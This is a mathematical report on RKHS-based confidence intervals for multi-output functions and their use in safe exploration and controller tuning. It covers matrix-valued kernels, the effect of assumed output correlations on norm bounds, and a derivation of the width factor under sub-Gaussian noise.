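# Confidence intervals for multi-output functions in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, and their use in safe exploration

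## The problem of trying untested settings, and the mathematics it needs

Safe exploration is the problem of tuning a system by trial and error when some of the trials could do damage. The learner, usually a program that proposes settings one at a time, has no formula for how the system responds and can find out only by running it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists controller tuning, robot learning and automated deep brain stimulation among the uses of such programs.

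The usual method gives every setting, tried or untried, a confidence interval, which is a range computed from the measurements so far that contains the true value with a stated probability. The learner tries a setting only if the range for every safety measure lies entirely on the safe side. Computing such a range for an untried setting requires an assumption about the unknown function, usually that it belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions with its own measure of how large and how rough each function is.

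### Several outputs, and no unsafe trial

*An Analysis of Safety Guarantees in Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen and Eichler, 2025) uses the example of tuning a PID controller, a common feedback controller with three gains. The learner picks the gains, commands a sudden step in the target value and records how closely the system follows. One trial can take seconds. Some gains make the system unstable, and the learner has no model to predict which ones.

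*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) states the problem in general form. Each setting x has one performance value f₀(x), which the learner wants to maximize, and q safety margins f₁(x), …, f_q(x), which must all be at least zero. A margin can be any quantity computed from a run. One of the paper's examples is the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle along the robot's path. If the robot has to stay half a metre away, subtracting half a metre from that distance makes zero the limit.

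The algorithm built on SafeOpt keeps safety margins separate from performance because a good performance score is poor evidence of safety. A controller with high gains can track its target closely on average and still overshoot, or demand more from the motors than they can give. SafeOpt had defined safety as performance above a minimum.

A trial at x returns a noisy value of every output, fᵢ(x) plus an error. Many methods for constrained optimisation let the learner try settings that violate the constraints during the search. Here, every setting the learner tries must have all its margins at or above zero. Because the functions are unknown, we can only require this to hold with high probability over the whole sequence of trials.

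The learner therefore has to start from a seed set of settings that the engineer already knows to be safe, perhaps from a simulation, though they may perform poorly. It also has to give up on finding the best setting overall, because unsafe settings may separate it from the seed set. Berkenkamp and colleagues aim only for the best setting that the learner can reach safely from the seed set.

### Why measurements alone are not enough

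Suppose the learner has measured a margin of exactly 1, without noise, at x = 0 and x = 1, and must decide whether it may try x = 0.5. A gentle curve that stays close to 1 fits the data, but so does a function that equals this curve except for a smooth dip, 0.01 wide, that reaches −1 at x = 0.5. Both functions produce the same measurements, so any rule that permits the trial when the first is the true function also permits it when the second is, and the trial then causes damage.

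More measurements do not help, because a narrower dip could still fit between any two tested settings. Assuming that the function is continuous, or even infinitely differentiable, does not help either, because neither property sets a specific limit on how fast the function can fall. The learner needs a quantitative limit on how much the value at an untested setting can differ from the values at tested ones. A known maximum slope would provide such a limit, and some methods use one. The RKHS assumption provides a similar limit in a form that suits regression.

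### Kernels, the RKHS and its norm

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two settings and returns a number for how strongly the values there are tied together. The running example of this report has settings on a line and uses the squared exponential kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

It equals 1 when the two settings are the same, 0.88 when they are 0.5 apart, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A function of two settings is a kernel only if it is symmetric and, for any finite list of settings, the matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues.

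Fix one argument at x₁, and the kernel becomes an ordinary function of the other, k(·, x₁), which for this kernel is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 with its centre at x₁. Weighted sums of such bumps, f = a₁k(·, x₁) + … + aₘk(·, xₘ), are the raw material of the RKHS. The inner product of two bumps is by definition the kernel value at their centres. Extending that rule to sums gives the squared norm

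‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The full space also contains the limits of such sums, and each kernel belongs to exactly one space of this kind. The property that gives the space its name is the reproducing property,

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩,

which makes evaluating f at x the same operation as taking its inner product with the bump at x. It follows that two functions a small distance apart in norm have nearly equal values at every single setting. Many other function spaces lack this feature: two functions there can be close on average and far apart at a point, which is no use to someone about to run a machine at that point.

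A bound on the norm now limits how much f can change from one setting to another. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, give the argument in a line. Apply the reproducing property at both settings and subtract:

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, then gives

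|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

Let B be an assumed upper limit on ‖f‖, with B = 1.5 in the running example. Between x = 0 and x = 0.5 the square root is 0.485, so f can change by at most 0.73. If we knew that the margin at 0 was exactly 1, we could conclude that the margin at 0.5 was at least 0.27. At x = 1 the permitted change is 1.33, so the inequality allows a margin as low as −0.33 there. Applied to a single bump, the same step gives |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x), which is 1.5 everywhere. So B limits both the size of f and how fast it can change.

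We can also use the norm to assess the dip from the thought experiment. Among functions that take the values y at a list of settings with kernel matrix K, the smallest possible norm is √(yᵀK⁻¹y). A function that equals 1 at x = 0 and at x = 1 can have a norm as low as 1.12. If it must also equal zero at x = 0.5, its norm is at least 6.39, and a narrow dip to −1 requires a far larger norm. A bound of B = 1.5 rules out every function that meets all three conditions, but B = 7 does not. Whether a trial halfway between two good measurements is judged safe can therefore depend on B, which the measurements do not supply. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most safe exploration algorithms take B as known, though it remains unclear how to obtain it reliably.

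### An estimate and a measure of uncertainty

With noisy data the learner needs an estimate that uses all the measurements at once. Kernel ridge regression chooses, among all functions g in the RKHS, the one that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² + λ‖g‖².

The first term rewards a close fit to the measurements y₁, …, yₙ. The second penalises a large norm, and the ridge parameter λ > 0 sets the exchange rate between the two. Although the space may have infinitely many dimensions, the minimiser is always a weighted sum of the n bumps centred at the measured settings, so finding it comes down to solving n linear equations. Write Kₙ for the n × n matrix of kernel values between measured settings, kₙ(x) for the column of kernel values between x and each of them, and I for the identity matrix. The estimate is

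μ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ y,

and a companion formula gives the uncertainty:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

The names "posterior mean" and "posterior variance" come from Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of settings have a joint Gaussian distribution. If f were such a function, with mean zero and covariance k, and if the noise were Gaussian with variance λ, then μ(x) and σ²(x) would be the mean and variance of f(x) given the data. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and notes that both lead to the same estimate, but only the random-function model also gives a variance.

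σ can still be interpreted without a random function, as a measure of how well a weighted sum of the bumps at the measured settings can approximate the bump at x. σ²(x) is the minimum, over all choices of weights, of the squared distance between the bump and the sum plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The distance matters because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz step above, it limits how far f(x) can be from the same weighted sum of measured values. The λ term penalizes large weights because they amplify noise. The approximation is good near the data, where σ is small, and fails far away, where σ returns to √k(x, x). σ depends on where the learner has measured but not on the measured values y, which do not appear in the formula.

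In the running example, the learner follows a single safety margin. It has tried its one seed setting, x = 0, and measured 1. The noise has mean zero and is at most 0.1 in size, and λ = 0.01. With one measurement, the matrix Kₙ + λI is the number 1.01, so μ(x) = k(x, 0)/1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.01.

| Setting x | Kernel value k(x, 0) | Posterior mean μ(x) | Posterior standard deviation σ(x) |
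|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The interval 0.87 ± 0.48 from the second row is not enough to declare x = 0.5 safe, because the band μ ± σ need not cover the true function. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a plotted example. The interval has to be μ ± βσ, where the width factor β comes from a proof that depends on what one takes to be random.

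### A fixed function and random noise

If f is modelled as a Gaussian process, f(0.5) is a Gaussian random variable with mean 0.87 and standard deviation 0.48, and the probability that it is negative is about 3 per cent. This is a Bayesian probability, which is correct on average over the population of functions described by the prior distribution. But a learner tuning a particular machine faces a single fixed function, whose margin at 0.5 is either negative or not. If the prior treats that kind of machine as rare, the 3 per cent figure gives the learner little protection.

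A frequentist guarantee treats f as fixed and unknown. Only the data are random, through the noise, and the stated probability must hold for every f in the RKHS with norm at most B. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove guarantees of this kind. They use the Gaussian process formulas but call the random-function model "only an aid to algorithm design". They also allow non-Gaussian noise, provided it is sub-Gaussian with some constant R. This means that, given everything that happened up to the choice of the current setting, the error ε satisfies E[exp(sε)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every real s. Noise with mean zero and size at most R meets the condition, so R = 0.1 in the running example.

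The frequentist and Bayesian assumptions hardly overlap, and neither is a stricter version of the other. For kernels with an infinite-dimensional RKHS, Scampicchio and colleagues note that a function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel with probability one, even though the posterior mean lies inside. Such a function has no finite norm, so no choice of B would be right for it. This is why Lübsen and Eichler arrive at two different width factors from the two assumptions. Both derivations assume that the learner has the correct kernel, so neither protects against a wrong one.

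For a single machine that must not break, the frequentist version seems to me to fit the question better, and the rest of the theory here uses it.

### One statement for all settings, outputs and rounds

The guarantee has to cover several outputs at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat the number of the output as one more input, so that f(x, i) is the value of output i at setting x and the ordinary formulas apply to the enlarged set of inputs. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, use a matrix-valued kernel instead and place a single norm bound on the whole vector of outputs. With subscripts for the number of rounds, the statement that a safe learner needs is

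P( |f(x, i) − μₜ(x, i)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x, i) for all x, all i and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The "for all" is inside the probability, so the guarantee covers every output, setting and round at once. With δ = 0.1, as in the running example, there is at least a 90 per cent chance over the noise that every interval is correct. In that case, a learner that only tries settings whose lower bounds are at least zero never makes an unsafe trial. The risk of any unsafe trial in the entire run is therefore at most 10 per cent.

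A weaker statement puts "for all" outside the probability, so that the interval holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each x, i and t separately. Suppose a thousand settings have true margins just below zero, and each interval has a 5 per cent chance of being too high. On average, fifty settings will look safe, and the learner will be free to try them. Because an unsafe setting can pass the test only if its interval is wrong, we can infer little from the error rate among all intervals about the error rate among the settings the learner picks.

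One fix is to make each interval wide enough that the chances of failure add up to δ. Teutsch and colleagues do this across rounds by allowing round t a failure probability of δ/πₜ, where the numbers 1/πₜ sum to one. With πₜ = π²t²/6 and δ = 0.1, the tenth round gets about 0.0006. For a continuous range of settings, they apply the same idea to a finite grid and use the smoothness of the kernel to control the error between grid points. Chowdhury and Gopalan use a different argument to cover all settings and all rounds, whereas an earlier result of the same type covered only a single fixed x.

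The learner's choices also depend on past noise, and adding up failure chances does not account for this. Suppose the true margin at some setting is 0, and each reading is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. The learner moves on after a positive reading and measures once more after a negative one. Its average reading is then +0.1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −0.1 a quarter of the time. This average has mean +0.025, even though every error has mean zero. Chowdhury and Gopalan's noise condition allows for such choices because it conditions on the past. The bounds of Teutsch and colleagues hold uniformly over settings and rounds, but they treat the measured settings as deterministic, so applying them to a learner that reacts to its data takes an additional argument.

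The effect can be large even at a point that the learner did not pick for its promising interval. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) compares measurements at settings fixed independently of the noise with measurements at settings that depend on earlier results. In the first case, under suitable conditions on the kernel, the necessary width grows only logarithmically with the number of measurements n. For the second case, Hu and Simchi-Levi construct a sampling rule on a fixed rectangle, with a simple linear function as the truth, and examine the error at one corner chosen before any data arrive. With probability at least 6/11, that error is at least of order n^(1/(4s)) posterior standard deviations, where s > 1/2 describes the smoothness of the kernel. They built the kernel for this purpose by adding a linear kernel and a periodic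 one. Whether a learner with the squared exponential kernel of the running example needs a comparable increase in width is still an open question.

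## Functions with several outputs: kernels, norms and what a correlation assumes

The formulas for μ(x) and σ(x) handle one function at a time, but a tuning problem has at least two, a performance value and a safety margin. Fitting a separate regression to each wastes data when the outputs come from the same physical process. If raising a gain affects both the tracking error of a robot arm and its peak motor torque, a measurement of one is evidence about the other. To use that evidence, the learner needs a kernel that correlates outputs as well as settings, and a norm for the whole vector of outputs. Both assume a degree of similarity between the outputs, and if that assumption is wrong, an unsafe setting can pass the safety test.

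### A kernel whose value is a matrix

We number the outputs, including performance, from 1 to m and write f(x) for the vector (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)). A matrix-valued kernel Γ takes two settings, x and x′, and returns an m × m matrix Γ(x, x′). The entry in row i and column j measures how strongly output i at x is related to output j at x′. In the Gaussian process model, this entry is the covariance of fᵢ(x) and fⱼ(x′).

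Swapping the two settings must transpose the matrix. In addition, for any settings x₁, …, xₙ and any vectors c₁, …, cₙ of m numbers each,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢᵀ Γ(xᵢ, xⱼ) cⱼ ≥ 0.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2020), in *No-regret Algorithms for Multi-task Bayesian Optimization*, state the condition in this form. The widely used review by Álvarez, Rosasco and Lawrence (2011), *Kernels for Vector-Valued Functions*, requires only that each single matrix Γ(x, x′) be positive semidefinite, which is too weak. With one output, that condition would allow any symmetric function that is never negative, such as the function that equals 1 when two settings are at most 1 apart and 0 otherwise. This function is not a kernel, because its matrix at the settings 0, 1 and 2 has an eigenvalue of −0.41.

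In the single-output case, the RKHS consists of weighted sums of bumps k(·, x) and their limits. With several outputs, each bump also has a direction c, and Γ(·, x)c is a function with m outputs. Choosing c = (1, 0) for two outputs puts a bump at x in output 1, together with whatever the kernel ties to it in output 2. The reproducing property becomes

⟨f, Γ(·, x)c⟩ = cᵀf(x),

so an inner product with a bump returns a weighted sum of the outputs at x. With c = (1, 0) this is the first output, and with c = (1, −1) it is the difference between the two. Wang and Jones (2026), in *Robust Error Bounds for Vector-Valued Kernel Ridge Regression*, define the space by requiring that every such weighted sum depend continuously on f. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

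|cᵀf(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(cᵀΓ(x, x)c).

A limit on the norm of f therefore limits every output at every setting, and every weighted sum of outputs as well.

### The output's number as an extra input

Berkenkamp and colleagues' device of making the output's number one more input describes the same functions without matrices. Write h(x, i) = fᵢ(x) and give h the scalar kernel

κ((x, i), (x′, j)) = Γ(x, x′)ᵢⱼ.

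The condition on Γ above is the usual condition for κ to be a kernel, written out for a list of pairs. The norm of h in the RKHS of κ equals the norm of f in the RKHS of Γ. The formulas for a single output, including the norm bound, therefore apply to h.

This view also works with incomplete measurements. In *Multitask Learning with No Regret*, Sessa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023) study a learner that reads only one output per trial. Each data point consists of an output number, a setting and a reading, and the kernel matrix has one row per reading, regardless of which output it came from.

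Wang and Jones (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization with Structured Measurements*, object that enlarging the input reduces the problem to scalars and cannot quantify the uncertainty of the whole vector. They are concerned with outputs such as entire trajectories. The objection has less force for a finite list of outputs, because the regression on h also gives the posterior covariance between (x, i) and (x, j), and the two descriptions lead to identical numbers. The descriptions differ in the error bounds one can prove from them. Chowdhury and Gopalan bound the length of the whole error vector, and get a smaller bound by working with the vector directly than by adding up separate bounds for h. However, the view through h is better suited to a learner that checks each margin against zero, because that learner needs an interval for each output. The direct bound uses the largest eigenvalue of the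 posterior covariance matrix, which is never smaller than the variance of any one output.

### From unrelated outputs to identical ones

The simplest matrix-valued kernel is diagonal, with a scalar kernel kᵢ for each output and zeros elsewhere, so each output can have its own smoothness. Measurements of one output then have no effect on the estimate of another, and the squared norm of f is the sum of the squared norms of its outputs. A single bound on the norm of f still connects the outputs, because the larger the norm of one output, the smaller the norms the bound allows for the others.

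A separable kernel has the form

Γ(x, x′) = k(x, x′)M,

with one scalar kernel k and a fixed positive semidefinite m × m matrix M. The correlation between outputs i and j is Mᵢⱼ/√(MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ), the same at every setting. Álvarez and colleagues trace this construction to geostatistics, where each output is a mixture of independent random functions that share the covariance k, and M records the mixing weights. It makes strong demands on a tuning problem. Because all outputs share k, a performance value that varies gently and a margin that drops steeply near a stability limit must have the same length scale. A correlation that is strong at low gains and weak at high ones does not fit the form at all.

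With many outputs, M has many entries, so authors often choose it from a one-parameter family that ranges from unrelated to identical outputs, but they parametrize the family differently. In the table, I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix whose entries are all 1.

| Source | Output matrix M | Unrelated outputs | Identical outputs | Value that gives two outputs a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
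| Álvarez and colleagues | ωJ + (1 − ω)I | ω = 0 | ω = 1 | ω = 0.9 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | ωI + (1 − ω)J/m | ω = 1 | ω = 0 | ω = 0.053 |
| Sessa and colleagues | (I + bJ/m)/(1 + b) | b = 0 | b → ∞ | b = 18 |

Copying ω = 0.9 from one paper into another paper's code would turn nearly identical outputs into nearly unrelated ones. The matrices also differ in scale. At a correlation of 0.9, the diagonal entries are 1 in the first row of the table and 0.53 in the other two rows, where every norm is therefore 1.38 times as large. A norm bound is only meaningful together with the matrix it was chosen for.

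A sum of separable kernels, k₁(x, x′)M₁ + k₂(x, x′)M₂ + …, does not require all outputs to share one length scale. Suppose two outputs follow the same slow trend, but only output 1 also has a faster ripple. The trend contributes a kernel with a long length scale times J, and the ripple contributes a kernel with a short length scale times the matrix with a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

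A sum of separable kernels is harder to simplify than a single one. For a single separable kernel, rotating the output axes to the eigenvectors of M makes the kernel diagonal and splits the regression into unrelated scalar problems. For a sum, one rotation has to diagonalise every matrix. Chowdhury and Gopalan note that this is impossible unless the matrices are simultaneously diagonalisable, which for rotations means that they share a full set of eigenvectors. The matrices of the trend and the ripple do not, because the eigenvectors of J point along the sum and the difference of the outputs, while those of the ripple's matrix point along the outputs themselves.

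### What a single norm bound asserts

For a separable kernel with an invertible M, Álvarez and colleagues give the norm as

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (M⁻¹)ᵢⱼ ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩,

where the inner products on the right are those of the scalar RKHS. If M is not invertible, its pseudoinverse takes the place of M⁻¹, and the space shrinks. With M = J, for example, it contains only functions whose outputs are all identical.

Take two outputs, and let M have ones on the diagonal and ρ off it. Rotating to the eigenvectors of M turns the formula into

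‖f‖² = ‖f₁ + f₂‖²/(2(1 + ρ)) + ‖f₁ − f₂‖²/(2(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0 the sum and the difference of the outputs each have weight one half. At ρ = 0.9 the sum has weight 0.26 and the difference has weight 5, so the norm penalises dissimilarity nineteen times as heavily as what the outputs have in common.

Even if each output has a scalar norm of 1, the joint norm depends on how the two functions relate. They may be identical, opposite (f₂ = −f₁) or orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero. Two bumps of the squared exponential kernel with centres 3 apart are nearly orthogonal, with an inner product of 0.01.

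| Relation between the outputs | Joint norm at ρ = 0 | Joint norm at ρ = 0.5 | Joint norm at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Orthogonal | 1.41 | 1.63 | 3.24 |
| Opposite | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.47 |

An engineer who expects similar outputs and sets ρ = 0.9 might reasonably choose B = 1.1, slightly above 1.03. If the outputs are in fact orthogonal, ‖f‖ is about three times B, which violates the assumption ‖f‖ ≤ B even though each output alone is exactly as smooth as the engineer believed. With ρ = 0, B = 1.42 would have been a valid bound for all three pairs.

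Sessa and colleagues give a version of this calculation for any number of outputs N. If every output has scalar norm at most B and is within εB in norm of the average of all the outputs, then with their matrix the joint norm is at most B√(N(1 + bε²)). For two outputs and b = 18, this bound rises from 1.41B for identical outputs to 6.16B at ε = 1, the case of the opposite pair. On their scale, this is the same 4.4-fold increase as in the last column of the table.

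The sign of ρ matters just as much. Chowdhury and Gopalan give the example of a drug's potency and its side effects, which tend to rise together. If the second output is a safety margin that falls as side effects rise, one would expect a negative correlation. With ρ = −0.9, the norms in the first and last rows of the table swap, so the opposite pair has a norm of 1.03 and the identical pair has a norm of 4.47.

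If M is invertible, any two functions from the scalar RKHS form a member of the joint space for any ρ, and only their norm depends on ρ. *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) compares spaces built from different correlation matrices in this way to carry a bound on the posterior mean from one matrix to another. Because membership does not depend on ρ, checking that the true function lies in the RKHS does not protect against a wrong correlation. The similarity assumption takes effect only through M and B together.

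The Cauchy–Schwarz bound puts this assumption in units that an engineer can judge. With c = (1, −1) it reads

|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ B√(2 − 2ρ).

With B = 1.5, as in the running example, and ρ = 0.9, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.67 at any setting, including untried ones. With ρ = 0, they can differ by up to 2.12. Someone who knows the machine may be able to judge whether 0.67 is plausible, but most people could not do the same for a norm.

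### The estimate, the covariance matrix and their cost

With a full vector yᵢ of readings from each of n trials, vector-valued ridge regression chooses the function g in the joint RKHS that minimises

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − g(xᵢ)‖² + λ‖g‖².

The minimiser is a sum of n bumps at the measured settings, each with its own direction. Let Gₙ be the nm × nm matrix made up of the blocks Γ(xᵢ, xⱼ), let Gₙ(x) be the nm × m matrix obtained by stacking the blocks Γ(xᵢ, x), and let y be all the readings in one column. Then

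μ(x) = Gₙ(x)ᵀ(Gₙ + λI)⁻¹y,

Γₙ(x) = Γ(x, x) − Gₙ(x)ᵀ(Gₙ + λI)⁻¹Gₙ(x).

The estimate is now a vector, and Γₙ(x) is an m × m posterior covariance matrix. The square root of its ith diagonal entry is the standard deviation σ(x, i) used in the interval for output i. The off-diagonal entries describe how uncertainties about different outputs are correlated. As with a single output, the formula for the uncertainty does not include the values of the readings, so σ is the same even when those values show the outputs to be less alike than M implies.

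Solving a system with nm unknowns takes a number of operations proportional to n³m³. A diagonal kernel splits the system into m separate ones, which together take a number of operations proportional to mn³. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that a separable kernel can require even fewer. They compute the eigenvectors of M once, project every reading onto them, and solve a scalar problem for each projection. For an eigenvalue ξ, the scalar problem is ordinary ridge regression with kernel k and ridge parameter λ/ξ. Since these problems share one kernel matrix and differ only in the ridge parameter, most of the computation is needed only once, and each round takes on the order of m² + (m + n)n² operations. For 20 outputs and 100 trials, n³m³ is 8 billion, while m² + (m + n)n² is about 1.2 million.

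The rotation also shows how ρ affects the estimate. At ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, the regression smooths the sum of the two outputs with a ridge parameter of 0.005 and their difference with one of 0.1, so it takes much more data to move the estimated difference away from zero than to move the estimated sum.

This reduction in computation requires complete vectors of readings and the same λ for every output. If some trials return only some of the outputs, Gₙ loses the rows and columns of the missing readings and no longer splits along the eigenvectors of M. The number of operations is then cubic in the number of readings. Lahr and colleagues give formulas for the posterior mean and covariance in this case, which also cover readings of a weighted sum of outputs.

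### What one output reveals about another

Suppose that the learner has measured output 1 at some setting, with λ = 0.01, and has no other data. Under the two-output kernel with ones on the diagonal of M, the variance of output 2 at that setting is

σ² = 1 − ρ²/(1 + λ).

The standard deviation was 1 before the measurement. It falls to 0.44 at ρ = 0.9 but only to 0.87 at ρ = 0.5, so a moderate correlation has little effect. Repeating the measurement would not help much, since σ cannot fall below √(1 − ρ²) however precisely the learner knows output 1. At ρ = 0.9 this limit is 0.436.

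The reduction nearly vanishes when every trial returns both outputs, as most trials on a real machine do. If the learner measures both at x = 0, the standard deviation of each output at x = 0.5 is 0.478 whether ρ is 0 or 0.9. Without noise, the estimate does not depend on M, because once the learner has measured output 2 at x = 0, the reading of output 1 there adds no information about output 2. The correlation matters only when readings are very noisy, since the second output then works somewhat like a repeated measurement of the first. With λ = 1, for instance, the standard deviation at x = 0 is 0.71 for ρ = 0 and 0.61 for ρ = 0.9.

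A simulation in Wang and Jones's paper on robust error bounds fits this calculation. They took 40 noisy samples of a curve in the plane, using a kernel whose two outputs have a correlation of one third, and compared joint regression with two separate regressions. The estimates were very similar. At each setting, the joint method bounded the error by a disc and the separate method by a box, which was generally more conservative because it allows both outputs to have their worst errors at once. The bounds for either output alone differed little. A disc helps with a decision that depends on both outputs together, but a safe learner that tests each margin separately gains little from it.

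The correlation is most useful when one output has been measured at settings where the other has not. Álvarez and colleagues mention predicting heavy-metal concentrations, which are expensive to measure, from cheaper and more densely sampled variables. In safe tuning, one output could be the margin in a simulator, where an unsafe trial does no harm, and the other the margin on the real machine. A learner could then reduce its uncertainty about a setting without running the machine there.

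A wrong correlation also does the most damage here. Suppose output 1 is the simulator's margin and output 2 is the machine's, each with scalar norm 1, and ignore noise. The interval for h is then μ ± Bσ, a known result that *Regret Bounds for Noise-Free Cascaded Kernelized Bandits* (Li and Scarlett, 2022) restates and extends to vector outputs. The learner assumes ρ = 0.9 and takes B = 1.03, the right value for identical outputs. The simulator returns a margin of 1 at x = 0. The resulting estimate for the machine is 0.9 with a half-width of 0.45, so the lower bound is 0.45 and the setting passes the safety test. But the machine's true margin at x = 0 is −1 if its function is the negative of the simulator's, and 0.01 if the two functions are nearly orthogonal, for example if the machine's is a bump centred at x = 3. Both values are far below the interval.

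Raising B until it covers every possible pair makes the interval correct but too wide to be useful. At ρ = 0.9 that takes B = 4.47, and the interval for the machine's margin becomes 0.9 ± 1.95. A scalar norm of 1 already limits the margin to between −1 and 1, without any simulator. The same happens at every other positive ρ. The largest joint norm of two outputs with scalar norm 1 is √(2/(1 − ρ)) and the standard deviation after the measurement is √(1 − ρ²), so the interval's half-width is their product, √(2(1 + ρ)), which exceeds 1.41. A measurement of one output cannot narrow the range of the other if we know only how rough each output is.

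The gain from a joint kernel therefore comes entirely from assuming that the outputs are alike, and someone has to supply that assumption along with M and B. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026) report in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* that estimating M from the first few trials is a poor substitute, because with so little data even the sign of the fitted correlation can be wrong.

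## Deriving the interval when the noise is random

The estimate μ(x) differs from f(x) because the ridge penalty pulls it towards zero and the readings contain noise. The norm bound B limits the error from the penalty. Limiting the error from the noise requires a probability argument that holds even though the learner uses earlier readings to choose the next setting.

### The two parts of the error

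With one output, the estimate is a weighted sum of the readings, μ(x) = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ. The weights w = (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹kₙ(x) depend on x and on the measured settings. Substituting yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ gives

μ(x) − f(x) = [Σᵢ wᵢf(xᵢ) − f(x)] + Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ.

The bracket contains no noise. By the reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most B times the distance between the bump at x and the weighted sum of the bumps at the measured settings. The weights w are the ones that attain the minimum in the description of σ² as an approximation problem, so

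σ²(x) = ‖k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢk(·, xᵢ)‖² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ².

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so the bracket is at most Bσ(x) and the sum of the squared weights is at most σ²(x)/λ.

If all the settings were fixed before the first trial, the noise part Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ would be sub-Gaussian with constant R√(Σᵢ wᵢ²), which is at most Rσ(x)/√λ. The usual tail bound would then give the width factor B + (R/√λ)√(2 log(2/δ)), or 3.95 in the running example, where R/√λ = 1. But this factor is valid for only one setting x in one round, and it fails once the learner uses its data to choose settings, because the weights then depend on the noise they multiply.

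### A bound on the noise for all settings and rounds

The remedy starts by separating x from the noise. Let S = Σᵢ εᵢk(·, xᵢ) be the sum of the bumps at the measured settings with the noise values as weights, and let V be the operator that turns a function g into Σᵢ g(xᵢ)k(·, xᵢ). The noise part of the error at x equals ⟨k(·, x), (V + λI)⁻¹S⟩. Since ⟨a, (V + λI)⁻¹b⟩ is itself an inner product of a and b, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies to it and gives

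|Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · Zₙ, where Zₙ² = ⟨S, (V + λI)⁻¹S⟩ = εᵀKₙ(Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ε.

Zₙ does not depend on x, so a limit on this one number covers every setting at once. The limit comes from a self-normalised inequality, so called because V, which sets the scale for S, comes from the same settings as S. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round n,

Zₙ ≤ R√(2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + Kₙ/λ)).

To prove it, pick a function g before any trial and form

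Mₙ(g) = exp(Σᵢ [g(xᵢ)εᵢ/R − g(xᵢ)²/2]).

Once the learner has chosen xᵢ, g(xᵢ) is a known number. The sub-Gaussian condition with s = g(xᵢ)/R then ensures that the ith factor of Mₙ(g) has an expected value of at most 1, given the past. Mₙ(g) starts at 1. Whatever rule the learner follows, its expected next value is at most its current value. Such a process is called a supermartingale.

Mₙ(g) becomes large when the noise lines up with g. The function that lines up best depends on the noise, so nobody can pick it in advance. The proof instead averages over all g, drawing g from a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance k/λ, independently of the data. The average is again a supermartingale that starts at 1, and the Gaussian integral has a closed form:

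M̄ₙ = exp(Zₙ²/(2R²)) / √det(I + Kₙ/λ).

The true f stays fixed throughout. Draws from the Gaussian process lie outside an infinite-dimensional RKHS, so Chowdhury and Gopalan compute the integral for the first d coordinates and then let d grow, in their 2020 paper on multi-task optimisation.

We stop the process in the first round where M̄ₙ exceeds 1/δ. The expected value of M̄ₙ when the process stops is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that M̄ₙ ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. Solving M̄ₙ ≤ 1/δ for Zₙ gives the inequality. It holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the learner does not have to divide δ among the rounds.

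Adding the two parts of the error gives |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) with

β = B + (R/√λ)√(2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + Kₙ/λ)).

Durand, Maillard and Pineau (2017), in *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization*, prove that, for any fixed λ > 0, this interval holds for all settings and rounds simultaneously. They present it as an extension of a 2011 result on finite-dimensional linear regression. Their notation differs slightly because they define the information gain as half the log-determinant.

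In the running example, B = 1.5, R/√λ = 1 and δ = 0.1. The single measurement has Kₙ = 1, so the log-determinant is log 101 = 4.62 and

β = 1.5 + √(4.61 + 4.62) = 4.54.

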